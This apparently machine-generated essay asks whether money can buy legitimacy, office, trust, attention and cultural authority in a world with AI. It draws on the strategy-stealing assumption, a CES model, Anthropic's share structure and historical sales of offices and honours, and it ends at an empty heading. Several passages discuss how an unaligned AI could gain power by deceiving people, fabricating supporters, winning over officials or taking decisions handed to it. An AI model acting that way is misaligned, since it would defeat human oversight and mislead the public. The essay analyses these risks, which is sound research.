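# Power That Money Cannot Buy: Legitimacy, Office, Trust, Attention and Cultural Authority in a World with AI

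## Why it matters whether resources can buy influence

Influence is the ability to change what happens, including what other people do and decide. Money can buy some kinds of influence. A company with enough of it can build a factory, rent a data centre or hire ten thousand people. Other kinds have no obvious price, such as a judge's power to pass sentence, a neighbour's recommendation or a scientist's standing among their peers. The difference matters for a common argument about advanced AI, which is that humans will keep most of their influence over the future as long as they own most of the world's resources and have AI systems that serve them.

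An unaligned AI pursues goals that people did not choose. An aligned AI acts as the people it serves want, which includes being honest and accepting their oversight. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) supposes that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. Based on an argument from game theory, one might hope that, in expectation, at least 99% of the universe's resources will end up going to things humans like.

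### The symmetry argument

In *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, Jessica Taylor imagines a game in which each player chooses an action and receives a nonnegative share of the total, with the shares always adding up to one. An unknown fact about the world may also affect the result. The game is symmetric, meaning that if two players swap actions, they swap shares and nothing else changes. If a coalition knows the strategy of the players outside it, then for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the total in expectation, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

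To prove this, take k = 100, so that the majority has 99% of the players and the minority 1%. The majority splits into 99 groups, each as large as the minority. Each group picks its actions with the same probabilities as the minority, independently of the other groups. All 100 groups are then in the same position, so by symmetry they have the same expected share, and since the shares add up to one, that share is 1/100. The 99 groups do not have to coordinate with one another, and each needs only as much internal coordination as the minority has.

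The theorem gives a majority only its proportional share, as Taylor agreed in the comments, and one reader found games in which a coalition of just under two-thirds of the players cannot get more than half. In the real world, the best way to gain resources depends on an agent's situation, including its location, so an "action" in the game has to mean a rule for turning that situation into a plan. Taylor left open how one agent could infer such a rule from another's behaviour well enough to copy it.

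The game's outcome depends mostly on two assumptions. The total is fixed, so no player can shrink it or threaten to, and the same action brings the same result whoever takes it. The second assumption is roughly right for money, since a dollar buys about as much electricity for one owner as for another. But it can be quite wrong for a seat in parliament, because the law may open the seat to one player and close it to another, however much each is willing to pay.

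### From resources to influence

To apply the result to the real world, Christiano needs his "strategy-stealing assumption". It holds that whatever plan an unaligned AI might follow to shape the distant future, a group of humans with similar resources can copy it and gain about as much flexible influence. The name comes from the theory of two-player games, where a "strategy-stealing" proof shows that the second player cannot have a sure win, since the first player could have used the same strategy. In the comments under the essay, Christiano explained that the humans' AI would find a plan by whatever procedure the other AI used to find its own, rather than by watching the other AI and imitating it.

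Influence is flexible when its holder can decide later what to use it for. The definition includes "flexible" because people do not yet know what they want in the long run. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, the standard example of an arbitrary goal, can commit everything to paperclips today. Humans need something they can hold now and use after they have thought about it. Capital, compute, energy and territory suit this well because owners can trade them for one another and use them for almost any goal. An office or a following is less flexible. An office comes with a mandate, and followers may leave if their leader changes purpose, as a congregation might if its pastor started selling insurance. So humans who matched an AI's gains in offices and followers might still have less flexible influence than if they had matched its gains in the stock market.

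Strategies for gaining resources also look the easiest to copy. If an unaligned AI finds a good way to make money, an aligned AI can do the same thing, except that, in Christiano's words, "the money goes into the aligned AI's bank account instead". He thinks the same is true of most ways of gathering resources. Some strategies less directly tied to money can be copied only under certain conditions. For example, a person may prefer to work with people who share their values. Others can copy that only if their own values are at least as common, so a majority can copy the strategy from a minority but not the reverse.

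Other writers give ownership similar weight but have different hopes for it. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* counts factories and data centres as capital, as well as money, and predicts that AI able to replace human labour will entrench whoever is already powerful and weaken society's incentive to care about people. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do more or less all the mental work people do.) In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank proposals for sharing out the wealth by how much control over capital they give to citizens. Cash payments from the state rank near the bottom. Shares that citizens hold and vote themselves rank near the top, below only machines that each owner could physically switch off, which Trammell and Ho include partly as an illustration. One reason the ranking matters is the fear that a state will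 stop paying people whose labour has become nearly worthless. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, since rich countries already support many people who do not work. But citizens who live on cash payments have control over capital only through their vote, which they did not buy.

History gives some reason to doubt that owning capital is enough to keep power. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* compares future humans, living off the returns on an AI economy, with the landed aristocracy on the eve of the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled the political system. Within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players, because the growth came from factories and railways they had not invested in, and because new owners kept part of the gains and reinvested them. A reply in the comments argues that solving alignment would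 change the comparison, because it would be as if aristocrats with X% of the capital had also had X% of the industrialists and workers wholly devoted to enriching them. That is a strong answer if the contest is over wealth, but it leaves open whether devoted agents can also win an electorate's consent, or a reputation, for the people they serve.

### Where copying breaks down

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. The one he considers most important is that people may learn to build capable AI without learning to align it, which would leave humans without the aligned AI they need to do the copying. Another violates the condition that the total is fixed. A group with 1% of the power could threaten to destroy the world unless it receives half, while those with the other 99% want the world to survive and so cannot make the same threat. Three of his exceptions directly concern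 power that money does not buy.

Christiano imagines a parliament with obscure rules, in which some manoeuvres favour one set of values over another. For example, the rules might make delay easy. This helps a lot if a member wants no new laws, but a member who wants to pass one gains nothing by talking for just as many hours. Even with equal money and skill, the second member has no equivalent move within the parliament, and can only act one level up, by replacing it with one whose rules favour neither side. Christiano writes that copying an opponent's strategy may be possible only at that level, and he is unsure whether it is possible even there.

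Persuasion is the next exception. It may be easier to win people over to a simple ideology (Christiano's example is "maximize the complexity of the universe") than to complicated and subtle values. People who hold the simple view can then gain influence through persuasion that those with subtler values cannot match, however much they spend. This could matter well before AI is very powerful, since it requires only that some ideas spread more easily than others. Experiments can test how much conversation with AI changes people's views. If an aligned AI takes its goal from what a certain person wants, an opponent can also redirect the AI by changing that person's mind. The person could guard against this by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions, but Christiano expects that many would refuse to live that way.

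People also care how they gain power, and an agent without such scruples may pull ahead. Christiano grants that strong scruples probably do violate the assumption, unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous. He guesses that the effect will be small, because most of what people want in the short term is compatible with defending themselves and gathering resources, though he is not confident. The guess seems safer for resources than for public support. A power station produces the same amount of electricity whether an honest or a dishonest company builds it. But a campaign can invent ten thousand supporters in an afternoon, while an honest rival has to find real ones. The honest campaign may make up some of the difference over time if people catch the liar and remember.

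Christiano's general answer to all such cases is that a large majority can stop a minority from doing something bad, rather than having to copy it. Humans with 99% of the resources could outlaw the invented supporters, or tax an AI that saves everything while they spend. This is surely right as far as it goes, and it greatly weakens the small examples. But stopping a minority requires laws that people obey, officials who enforce them, enough trust within the majority to act together, and some agreement about what is going on, and wealth alone doesn't supply these. An unaligned AI that spent its 1% on dividing the majority or winning over its officials would be attacking what the majority needs in order to stop it.

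He concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on, as long as one then goes through the ways it could fail. He allows that someone who found enough failures might stop treating it as the default. Under the assumption, alignment research also has less to achieve, because an aligned AI would need only to keep its users competitive while they work out what they want.

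Wei Dai, whom Christiano credits with drawing attention to the persuasion problem, doubted in the comments that this assumption should be the default. He argued that an AI that accepts correction will go along with its users' many mistakes. If they fail to understand a subtle long-term plan, for example, they can't copy it. Christiano replied that users don't have to understand the plan, because they can ask for something like flexible influence that leaves them in control. Dai then asked what happens when users fail to see that a certain kind of resource, such as reputation, is valuable. Christiano answered that if users expect a rival's resources to prove more useful than their own, their AI will do better by their own standards if it pursues the same kind. Dai objected that a chess player facing a superhuman opponent may know that the opponent is taking the better squares and still have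 no remedy except to let a machine choose every move.

Christiano's answer works best for things with a market price, because even an uninformed owner can see from a rising price that others want them. Reputations and alliances have no such price, so people may notice late that a rival has been accumulating them. Dai's doubt therefore seems justified for reputations and alliances, but weaker for capital and compute. Other readers went further and took the eleven failures as a reason to reject the assumption.

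### Five sources of influence that are hard to buy

A source of influence is non-fungible if general-purpose resources cannot buy it, or can buy it only slowly, partly or at a loss. This is a matter of degree, since wealth often does turn into other kinds of power, and it is useful to know the price of each conversion, how long it takes and how much is lost. Legitimacy, office, trust, attention and cultural authority all seem to fit the definition, at least at first sight.

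Legitimacy is the belief of those who are ruled that the ruler has the right to rule. A driver will pay a parking ticket from the city but ignore one from the richest man on the street. Public office is power that comes with a formal position. If a building inspector refuses a billionaire a permit, the billionaire may lobby, sue or bribe, but he cannot sign the form himself. Trust networks are sets of parties who rely on one another's commitments because of past dealings or shared ties. Parents will leave a child for the evening with a neighbour they have known for ten years, but not with a stranger who offers to do it for less. Attention is scarce because each person has only so many waking hours. An advertiser can pay for the thirty seconds before a video, but the viewer may spend them reading a message from a friend. Cultural and epistemic authority is standing in matters of taste and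 belief that leads people to accept a source's word as a reason. Patients take a pill because the doctor recommends it, but many would reconsider if they learned that the manufacturer had paid for the recommendation, because the payment undermines the authority it was meant to buy.

Some kinds of influence are hard to buy, which could help humans or hurt them. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models the bargain between humans and a far more capable AI. Without alignment, humans in the model stay as well off as they were before AI only while they have leverage. They have leverage if the AI depends on something they supply, or if they can impose costs on it that are large relative to what it can produce. If an AI needed votes, consent or trust that only humans can give, humans would have the first kind of leverage, and might keep it after their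 labour had lost its value. But if an AI can win these things by persuasion or fraud, humans may be unable to buy them back even with 99% of the world's capital.

Alignment has a narrower meaning in that model than in the comparison between honest and unrestrained AI. Mohseni treats it as the weight, from 0 to 1, that the AI's payoff gives to the human payoff. An AI with a weight of 1 might still deceive voters if it expected the deception to benefit them. An AI that is honest and accepts oversight must not do that, even on its users' behalf and even when a rival is doing it to them. How much its users lose as a result depends on how much support, trust and attention deception can win, and on how long the deceiver can keep them.

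## How influence can diverge from resource share

A billionaire can buy a newspaper, but not a seat on the supreme court, the respect of journalists or a thirty-year friendship with the mayor. Different barriers prevent each of these purchases, which matters because AI may weaken some barriers and leave others unchanged.

### Four obstacles to purchase

Some things cannot be bought because a rule forbids their sale. The political philosopher Michael Walzer called such forbidden sales "blocked exchanges" and thought that every society has some. *Spheres of Justice #6* (2019), a summary of his chapter on money, lists many of them. Citizens may not sell their votes, officials may not sell their decisions, and nobody may buy a political office, a way out of jury duty or a Pulitzer Prize. Walzer thought it right for someone who builds a better mousetrap to profit from it, and objected only when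 the profits began to buy control over people as well as goods.

Love and friendship are also on the list, although no law is needed to block their sale. The philosopher Michael Sandel (2013) points out that money can buy kidneys, as the black market shows, so the question is whether the law should allow it. Votes would also soon have a price if the police stopped enforcing the law against buying them. A ban of this kind works only as well as it is enforced, and enforcement depends on officials who refuse to sell their own decisions.

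Friendship is different because paying for it destroys it. In *States That Are Essentially By-Products*, the social theorist Jon Elster (1983) discusses states that come about only as a side effect of actions with some other aim. For example, a person who sets out to be spontaneous has already failed. Elster says people make the mistake of trying to produce such states deliberately because they are useful, or of assuming that somebody must have planned the ones they see.

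Esteem seems to be a state of this kind. Brennan and Pettit (2000), in *The Hidden Economy of Esteem*, quote Elster's axiom that "nothing is so unimpressive as behaviour designed to impress". They add that people cannot give esteem at will, because esteem is a judgement and people cannot choose what they judge to be true. Someone who offers to think well of a stranger for $1,000 can deliver only compliments. People also can't transfer the esteem they receive, so a surgeon cannot give her colleagues' admiration to her nephew.

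Brennan and Pettit do not think these limits are absolute. They take the axiom to mean that behaviour impresses less to the extent that it is designed to impress, so people who also have better motives can still earn some esteem. They also note that a company can buy another company's reputation along with its brand name, because customers often do not know who owns the name. Their later book, *The Economy of Esteem*, calls esteem an "untradable commodity" but holds that performance, publicity and presentation all affect how much of it a person gets. Money buys a good deal of publicity and presentation. It works best when the audience doesn't notice the payment, so a buyer who is willing to hide it has an advantage.

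A fixed supply is a weaker obstacle. The supply of land is more or less fixed, yet people buy land every day. Extra money cannot create more of a thing in fixed supply, so a rich newcomer can gain only at someone else's expense. Only one candidate can come first in an examination, and people have only 24 hours a day to pay attention to anything. Brennan and Pettit argue that even esteem for kindness or honesty is partly comparative. Where most householders ignore the litter outside their fences, one who clears it wins admiration, but would win much less if everyone did the same. As more people compete for esteem, each has to do more to get it.

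Other kinds of power take time to build. In *Forms of Capital*, the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu compares becoming a cultivated person to getting a suntan, because nobody can do either for someone else. Connections also take time, since a person can call on an old friend in a crisis only if the two kept up the friendship when neither needed anything.

This obstacle may be lower for AI in one respect. Bourdieu assumed that cultivation dies with the person who has it, but a company can copy a trained model onto thousands of machines, and each copy starts with the full skill. People's experience of dealing with the AI still has to build up separately. A twenty-year record of keeping promises takes twenty years to build, although an AI that talks with a million people a day will quickly accumulate many short interactions.

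### Turning money into standing

Bourdieu distinguishes three forms of capital. Economic capital is money and whatever converts directly into it. Cultural capital includes knowledge, taste, books, paintings and educational qualifications. Social capital is what a person can draw on through connections and group membership. He argues that cultural and social capital ultimately derive from economic capital, but only through conversions that take work and can fail.

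He measures a conversion by the labour time it takes, counting both the work already stored in the capital and the work needed to change its form. A wealthy family can pay for a child to stay in education until 25 and can free a parent to spend time with the child at home, but the child still has to do the learning. Turning money into connections also takes more than money. A carefully chosen present creates a bond that the same sum in cash would not, because the giver has added time and thought. Delay also helps, because repaying a favour on the spot makes it a trade. If the favour is left open for years, the recipient may come to feel gratitude, though the giver risks the favour being forgotten.

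According to Bourdieu, the better a conversion of money into another form of advantage hides its origin, the greater the risk of loss. A father who leaves his daughter shares in a company passes on their full value, in plain view. If he pays for her education instead, her later success looks like her own merit, but she may fail the examinations, and she can't sell her degree or leave it to her children. Families accept that risk when the law or public opinion makes open inheritance difficult. Employers face a similar problem when they want someone's cultural standing. Bourdieu asks how they can buy it without buying the person, since the person's support is valuable partly because it appears independent.

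Institutions can shorten the time it takes to gain standing. A self-taught engineer may have to prove herself again with every client, while a graduate can point to a certificate whose value the law guarantees. Bourdieu notes that the last candidate to pass a competitive examination and the first to fail may differ by a single mark and yet have quite different careers. If a health ministry licensed an AI to prescribe drugs, the AI would immediately gain standing that might otherwise have taken years to build.

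His claim that everything goes back to money "in the last analysis" is hard to test, because he can count any success as a conversion of money and any failure as a loss during conversion. His account of losses and delays doesn't depend on that claim. If that account is right, a rich AI or a rich group of humans could obtain many things that are not directly for sale, but later and with less certainty than a factory.

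### A simple model

A formula can show how much an agent's influence depends on the way its resources combine with other kinds of power. The numbers here are only illustrative. Let M be the agent's share of the world's general-purpose resources and L its share of some source of influence that money cannot buy, such as public office. Suppose its influence is the square root of M times L.

An AI with 1% of M and 1% of L then has 1% of the influence, the same as if only resources mattered. If it has 1% of M but 10% of L, it has about 3.2% of the influence, more than three times its share of resources. So an agent that is good at gaining office or support can have influence beyond its wealth, although its lack of money still limits that influence.

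Suppose an AI has half of M and no L. Under the square-root formula, which multiplies M by L, it has no influence. It may own half the world's factories, but without any officials on its side it could not get a permit to run them or a court to protect them. If influence is instead the plain average of M and L, the AI has 25% of it. The result here depends almost entirely on which formula we choose, and that choice depends on whether we think money can bring influence without office.

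Finally, suppose officials hand 60% of their decisions to that AI, so that its effective L is 0.6. The square-root formula now gives it about 55% of the influence, up from nothing, even though it has bought no office and owns no more than before. The plain average also gives 55%, because the choice of formula makes little difference when an agent's two shares are close together.

Both formulas belong to a family that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, and often use to describe how firms combine labour and machinery:

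influence = (a·M^r + (1 − a)·L^r)^(1/r)

The weight a, between 0 and 1, is the importance of resources relative to L. The number r, which is at most 1, determines how easily one can substitute for the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r). With equal weights, r = 1 gives the average of M and L, and as r approaches 0 the formula approaches √(ML). As r falls without limit, influence approaches the smaller of the two shares, so extra money adds no influence for anyone whose L is smaller than their M.

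| The AI's shares | Average (σ infinite) | σ = 2 | Square root (σ = 1) | σ = 1/2 | Smaller share (σ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M 1%, L 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| M 1%, L 10% | 5.5% | 4.3% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 1% |
| M 50%, L 0% | 25% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| M 50%, L 60% | 55% | 54.9% | 54.8% | 54.5% | 50% |

If σ is 1 or less, an agent without any L has no influence, however rich it is. If σ is above 1, money alone gets it somewhere. (Except under the plain average, the influence of all parties can add up to less than 100%. In the third row, if everyone else together holds the other half of M and all of L, the square-root total is only about 71%. Rescaling the totals to 100% still leaves the AI at zero in that row, and barely changes its other square-root figures in the table.)

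The formula leaves out the conversion of M into L. Suppose the AI with half of M and no L gives up 10 points of M and gets only 2 points of L in return. Under the square-root formula, its influence rises from zero to about 9%. Under the plain average, the same trade lowers its influence from 25% to 21%. So if money is a poor substitute for office or consent, a rich AI with neither has a strong reason to get a little of either, even at a very poor exchange rate or by fraud.

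### How far money can stand in for the rest

Evidence about σ has to come from agents with a lot of one input and very little of the other, because all the formulas give the same result when the two are balanced. Such agents are rare among humans. Even an unpopular billionaire can usually vote, sue and sign contracts, so studies of rich people reveal little about how much influence wealth would give an owner with no legal standing.

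Prices can also help measure influence. If the cost of winning officials' support rises and wealthy interests spend a larger part of their budget on it, they probably have no good alternative, which points to a σ below 1. If they spend a smaller part, they have found other ways to get what they want, and σ is above 1. When a company has both voting and non-voting shares with the same claim on profits, the gap between their prices is a direct but rough measure of what investors will pay for the vote.

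Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, separated money from votes almost completely when it filed to go public in October 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of stock. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the only Class F share, which has no economic rights but carries 50.1% of the vote on almost all shareholder decisions. New shares cannot dilute it. The public can buy Class A shares, which together never have more than 49.9% of the vote. According to the filing, their holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome". Another single share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees include the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, elect a majority of the board. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have the same economic rights as Class A but no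 vote except where the law requires one.

The co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and doing so will not take away their controlling vote. But if a majority of them cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The controlling vote ends once the number of co-founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days.

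An investor can therefore have a great deal of M and almost no L within this company. But investors knew the rules when they bought and could have invested elsewhere. Large investors have opposed such arrangements for years, with little success. According to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, cited by Lichtenberg, 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. One reason may be that buyers have done well. Since 1980, technology companies with two classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years.

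Four months earlier, Anthropic had itself been subject to a rule that its money could not override. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar every foreign national from two of the company's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The officials could do this without owning any part of the company. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company said it therefore had to switch the models off for all its customers. The department lifted the controls on June 30 after a review of national security concerns. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that Anthropic worked with the government during the review.

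On a single decision, both cases look more like the square root than the average. No number of Class A shares can outvote the co-founders when they agree, and Anthropic could not lift the order itself. Over more time and more decisions, people and companies with money have more ways to get what they want. An investor without votes can sell, and a business partner can bargain over what it supplies. A company can negotiate with a ministry or take it to court, and get its models back within three weeks. So σ probably varies across politics. It seems low when a rule specifies who decides, and higher when there is time to find another route.

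### Power that suits some values better than others

A single L is also a simplification. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* starts with a similar one. It treats power as a single quantity, of which humanity now has 100%, and examines how that share could fall to zero. It later acknowledges that power may differ from one set of values to another. For example, an AI might become more powerful if all humans were dead, but humans would not, so they can't copy a plan to bring that about.

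*Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user’s behalf* describes an imaginary world whose sun will turn either green or blue in ten years. Nobody knows which, and people cannot settle their disagreement about it. Some buy solar panels that absorb green light, and others buy panels that absorb blue light. The question of who has the most power then has no single answer, because someone with only green-light panels will be rich if the sun turns green and have nothing if it turns blue.

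An AI that doesn't know what its user believes can still protect the user's share of the energy by splitting the user's budget between green and blue panels to match the proportions in the world. Suppose the world has 100 panels, 60 green and 40 blue, and the user can afford 10. With 6 green and 4 blue, the user gets 10% of the energy whichever colour the sun turns. If the user buys 10 green panels instead, while everyone else still owns 54 green and 36 blue, the user gets nearly 16% of the energy under a green sun and none under a blue one.

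The post draws a general strategy from this, which is to estimate which kinds of power an unaligned AI would seek and have the aligned AI get the same kinds for its user. It applies the idea to patience as well as beliefs, since an agent that cares more about the distant future will want different assets from one that cares about next year. This partly answers the worry that people may not notice which kinds of power matter, because their AI can learn from what a rival pursues.

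But the hedge works only because both kinds of panel are for sale. Suppose a rival AI puts 40% of its effort into winning a popular following. An aligned AI can conclude that it should do the same for its user, but it still has to work out how to win followers. If the rival wins them by lying, an honest AI has to find another method, which may be slower.

### When power that money cannot buy is a threat

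Three questions are therefore worth asking about each source of influence. Can money buy it? Can an AI gain it by its own efforts, honest or not? Can an honest AI under human oversight gain it as effectively as an AI without those limits?

If money can buy a source of influence, humans with most of the money can get most of it. If money can't buy it and no AI can gain it, it stays with humans, and an unaligned AI has to bargain with them for it. If AI can gain it and honesty is no handicap, the strategy-stealing assumption holds much as it does for capital, because humans with 99% of the resources have 99% of the AI effort working to gain it for them. The remaining case is a source that an unaligned AI can gain but an honest one can't, or can't gain nearly as well.

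How much an unaligned AI gains by lying depends on how much more effective lying makes it and on its share of resources. Suppose that the supply of L is fixed and that each side wins a share in proportion to its resources multiplied by its effectiveness. An AI with 1% of the resources would have to be 11 times as effective as its honest rivals to win 10% of L, and 99 times as effective to win half. With half the resources, it would win two-thirds of L by being twice as effective. On these assumptions, a modest advantage from lying is tolerable while humans have far more resources than the AI, but becomes serious as the AI's resources approach theirs.

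Gaining a source of influence "as well" as a rival has to include gaining it as soon. An honest AI that builds trust as fast as its rival but starts five years later may never catch up, at least where people have room for only a few trusted advisers. The benefit must also go to the people the AI serves. If millions of people grow fond of a chatbot, the resulting influence may belong to the company that runs it or to the chatbot itself, not to the users.

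Humans can also give away a source of influence that no AI could have bought or won. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* compares this to investing in a Ponzi scheme, which accepts the money and then refuses to return it. Losing half in this way need not be a catastrophe, since the other half remains, but the new holder may increase its part faster. In the essay's example, an investor with $100 gives $50 to a rival who triples its money every year, while the investor only doubles the remaining $50 each year. After ten years the rival has 98% of the total.

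Bourdieu saw the same risk in ordinary representation. A union or party becomes far stronger by letting one person speak for all its members, but the spokesperson can turn that strength against them. Members can usually vote the spokesperson out. Officials who hand 60% of their decisions to an AI have a similar safeguard as long as they can take those decisions back and still know enough about them to notice when they should.

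## How wealth became office, rank and social standing in the past

For centuries governments openly sold public office, which is on Walzer's list of things that money may not buy. The French crown sold judgeships, the Qing emperors of China sold entry to the civil service, and until 1871 most British army officers paid for their rank. Buyers usually got what they paid for, but how much power it gave them varied greatly.

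### Offices as property in France

French kings began selling offices in the thirteenth century, according to *The Sale of Offices, Corruption, and Formalization* (Huang, 2024). The practice was embarrassing enough that from 1493 judges had to swear they had not bought their posts. In 1523 Francis I set up a bureau to handle the money, and sales became open policy. The number of office-holders rose from 4,041 in 1515 to 46,047 in 1665. Kings who were short of money created new offices to sell. In 1552 Henry II created 540 unnecessary court offices, and he also divided single posts among men who each served a quarter of the year.

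At first, if the holder of a French office died within 40 days of passing it on, the transfer was void and the office went back to the king. From 1604 holders could remove that risk by paying a yearly tax, the paulette, of one-sixtieth of the office's value. They could then sell the office or leave it to a son, though the king still had to approve the new holder. By 1635 the average price of an office had risen fivefold. A councillor's seat in the Parlement of Paris, the most important royal court, cost about 100,000 livres in the seventeenth century.

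The salary was usually less than 1% of the price, so buyers mainly wanted the privileges, the fees and the rank. The more expensive offices made the holder a noble, but most made the family's nobility hereditary only after about three generations. The post of king's secretary ennobled the whole family sooner, once the holder had served for twenty years or died in office. People called it *savonnette à vilain*, or soap for commoners.

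Money alone did not get a buyer to the top. Judges needed legal training as well as the price of the seat, and the king did not sell the post of intendant, the official who ran a province for him. But a bought judgeship could be the first step towards becoming an intendant, because after six years in a parlement a judge could apply for the mid-ranking post from which intendants usually came.

Selling offices brought the crown income but weakened its control, because it could not easily dismiss a man who owned his job. Louis XIV's minister Colbert planned to buy back most of the offices within three or four years. In 1670 he claimed to have bought back 20,000, though according to a review in H-France, historians had yet to verify that figure. By the last decades before the Revolution there were about 70,000 offices, worth over 800 million livres, while the government's total revenue in 1788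 was at most 500 million. According to Doyle's *Venality*, nobody imagined that the state could ever buy the owners out. The revolutionaries abolished the system in 1789 and promised compensation, but sales returned for a few professions in the nineteenth century. Doyle's *The Sale of Offices in French History* notes that the cabinet decided only in the 1990s to end the monopoly of 400 official auctioneers, which dated from the sixteenth century.

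### A place in the queue in Qing China

The Qing dynasty, which ruled China from 1644 to 1912, is famous for choosing officials by examination, but it also sold degrees, titles and offices. Degrees and titles were on sale all year round, while posts with real duties were sold in special rounds to pay for wars and floods. A student's place at the Imperial Academy, which could lead to office, cost between 60 and 108 taels of silver. A county magistrate's basic salary was 45 taels a year, but he could expect far more from unofficial fees.

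Buyers usually got a place among the candidates for future vacancies. Theobald, in *Beamtenernennung, Anwartschaft auf ein Amt und Beamte auf Probe im späten Kaiserreich*, compares the examinations to hell and the wait for a job afterwards to purgatory. Buyers who got a post could also lose it. The Kangxi emperor ruled that they could be promoted only if their superiors found them competent after three years, and that the rest had to leave office.

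Campbell (2023), reviewing Lawrence Zhang's *Power for a Price*, adds that regulations kept men with purchased degrees out of nearly all high offices. The Yongzheng emperor liked having such men in the lower ones because they formed fewer cliques than examination graduates and were easier to remove. Chinese buyers became more dependent on the emperor, unlike French buyers, who gained some independence from the king.

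Historians disagree about how much these sales mattered. Huang thinks they had little effect on the bureaucracy, because the state mostly sold titles and qualifications that carried no power. Zhang, who assembled a list of 10,978 purchasers, found that sales were routine. Families with a record of examination success bought degrees for their other sons, and even holders of the highest degree paid for promotions and transfers. Zhang's view fits the nineteenth century better, since the share of officials outside the capital with purchased degrees rose from 30% in 1830 to 50% in 1869.

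By then the government was selling eligibility for office to far more people than it had jobs for. Waits grew so long that prices collapsed. In 1906, 257,600 people who had qualified by payment were waiting for office, more than six times the official limit of 40,000.

### Buying a regiment

In 1837, the official price of a British infantry commission was £450 for the lowest officer's rank and £4,500 for a lieutenant-colonel, who usually commanded a regiment. An officer buying a higher rank paid only the difference in price, and got his money back by selling his commission when he retired. According to *The Problem of Purchase Abolition in the British Army 1856-1862* (Slater, 1979), about three-quarters of officers bought their commissions.

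Officers often paid much more than the official price for a commission. Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, quotes an army agent who thought anything under double the official price was very reasonable for a cavalry commission. Lord Cardigan, who later led the Charge of the Light Brigade, paid £35,000 for command of the fashionable 11th Hussars, when the official price was around £6,000.

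In the British army, money mainly bought faster promotion. Senior officers had the first chance to buy each vacancy, but if they could not afford it, a richer junior was promoted over them. General Havelock, a hero of the war in India, had spent 24 years in the most junior ranks, according to an article in one of Charles Dickens's magazines (Dickens Journals Online). Officers with money behind them saw little reason to please their superiors. In a 1793 letter quoted in Woodall's *The Abolition of Purchase in the British Army*, a general complained that no young man cared a farthing what his commander thought of him, because his promotion depended on his friends' money.

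But nobody could buy the rank of general, which went by seniority, or a commission in the artillery or engineers. A colonel could also turn away a rich man whose background he disliked. Slater argues that the system lasted so long because it gave the government cheap officers from propertied families, who had no wish to overthrow the political order. If that is right, the high price of a commission was useful to the government partly because it kept out people without property.

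Ending the sale of British army commissions was expensive. When the House of Lords stalled the government's bill in July 1871, ministers had Queen Victoria issue a royal warrant cancelling the rules that allowed the sales. Hansard dates the warrant to 20 July, with effect from 1 November. The compensation included an estimated £3 million for the illegal payments above the official price. In Hansard, the MP Peter Rylands objects that officers could have gone to prison for making those payments. Sir George Grey replies that the authorities had ignored the practice for decades, and that a young officer could hardly have been promoted without it. Parliament sided with Grey, and the *Regulation of the Forces Act 1871* waived the penalties and compensated the officers.

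### How sale made honours worth less

An honour carries little power of its own, so its value depends on what other people think of it. James I of England sold so many knighthoods that people joked about "thirty-pound gentlemen", a phrase explained in The Map of Early Modern London's *Jacobean Inflation of Honours* (2022). In 1611 he began selling a higher rank, the baronetcy. A gentleman of good birth with an income of £1,000 a year could buy one for £1,095, payable over three years and supposedly enough to keep thirty soldiers in Ireland for that time. He and his heirs were called "Sir" and ranked above ordinary knights, but they had no seat in the House of Lords.

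James promised that England would never have more than 200 baronets. Cokayne's *Complete Baronetage* cites a count of 204 or 205 creations, and the view that the king nevertheless kept his bargain. The cap did not cover Irish baronets, whom James began creating in 1619. The historian Lawrence Stone found that by 1622 the price of a baronetcy had fallen to about £220.

A king who sells titles has a reason to sell too many. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people each hold a title worth £1,000, and that one more sale would lower the value of every title to £995. The king receives £995 from the new buyer, while the existing holders together lose £1,000. He gains from each sale until buyers notice that the sales are lowering the value of titles and offer less.

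Titles also lose value because of who buys them. A knighthood suggests that its holder has done something to deserve it. Once anyone with £10,000 can buy one, the holder's neighbours probably learn nothing new from it, because it shows only that the holder had the money.

When David Lloyd George was British prime minister, from 1916 to 1922, brokers sold honours. The best known, Maundy Gregory, and others asked about £10,000 for a knighthood, £30,000 or more for a baronetcy and at least £50,000 for a peerage, which came with a seat in the House of Lords. Much of the money went into Lloyd George's political fund. He gave out roughly 1,500 knighthoods in six years, and Cardiff had so many new knights that people called it the City of Dreadful Knights.

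In June 1922 the British honours list included a peerage for Sir Joseph Robinson, a South African mining magnate who had recently lost his final appeal in a fraud case. The outcry led Robinson to decline the title. The Honours (Prevention of Abuses) Act of 1925 then made it a crime to give or take money for an honour. The honours broker Maundy Gregory carried on, and in 1933 a court fined him £50 and sent him to prison for two months for offering to arrange a knighthood for a naval officer.

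French offices stayed in demand even when there were many of them. The price of a councillor's seat in the Parlement had halved by the middle of the eighteenth century, but Doyle reports that overall demand for offices was higher than ever. An office came with privileges and income that were useful no matter how many other people held one.

### Marriage, schooling and land

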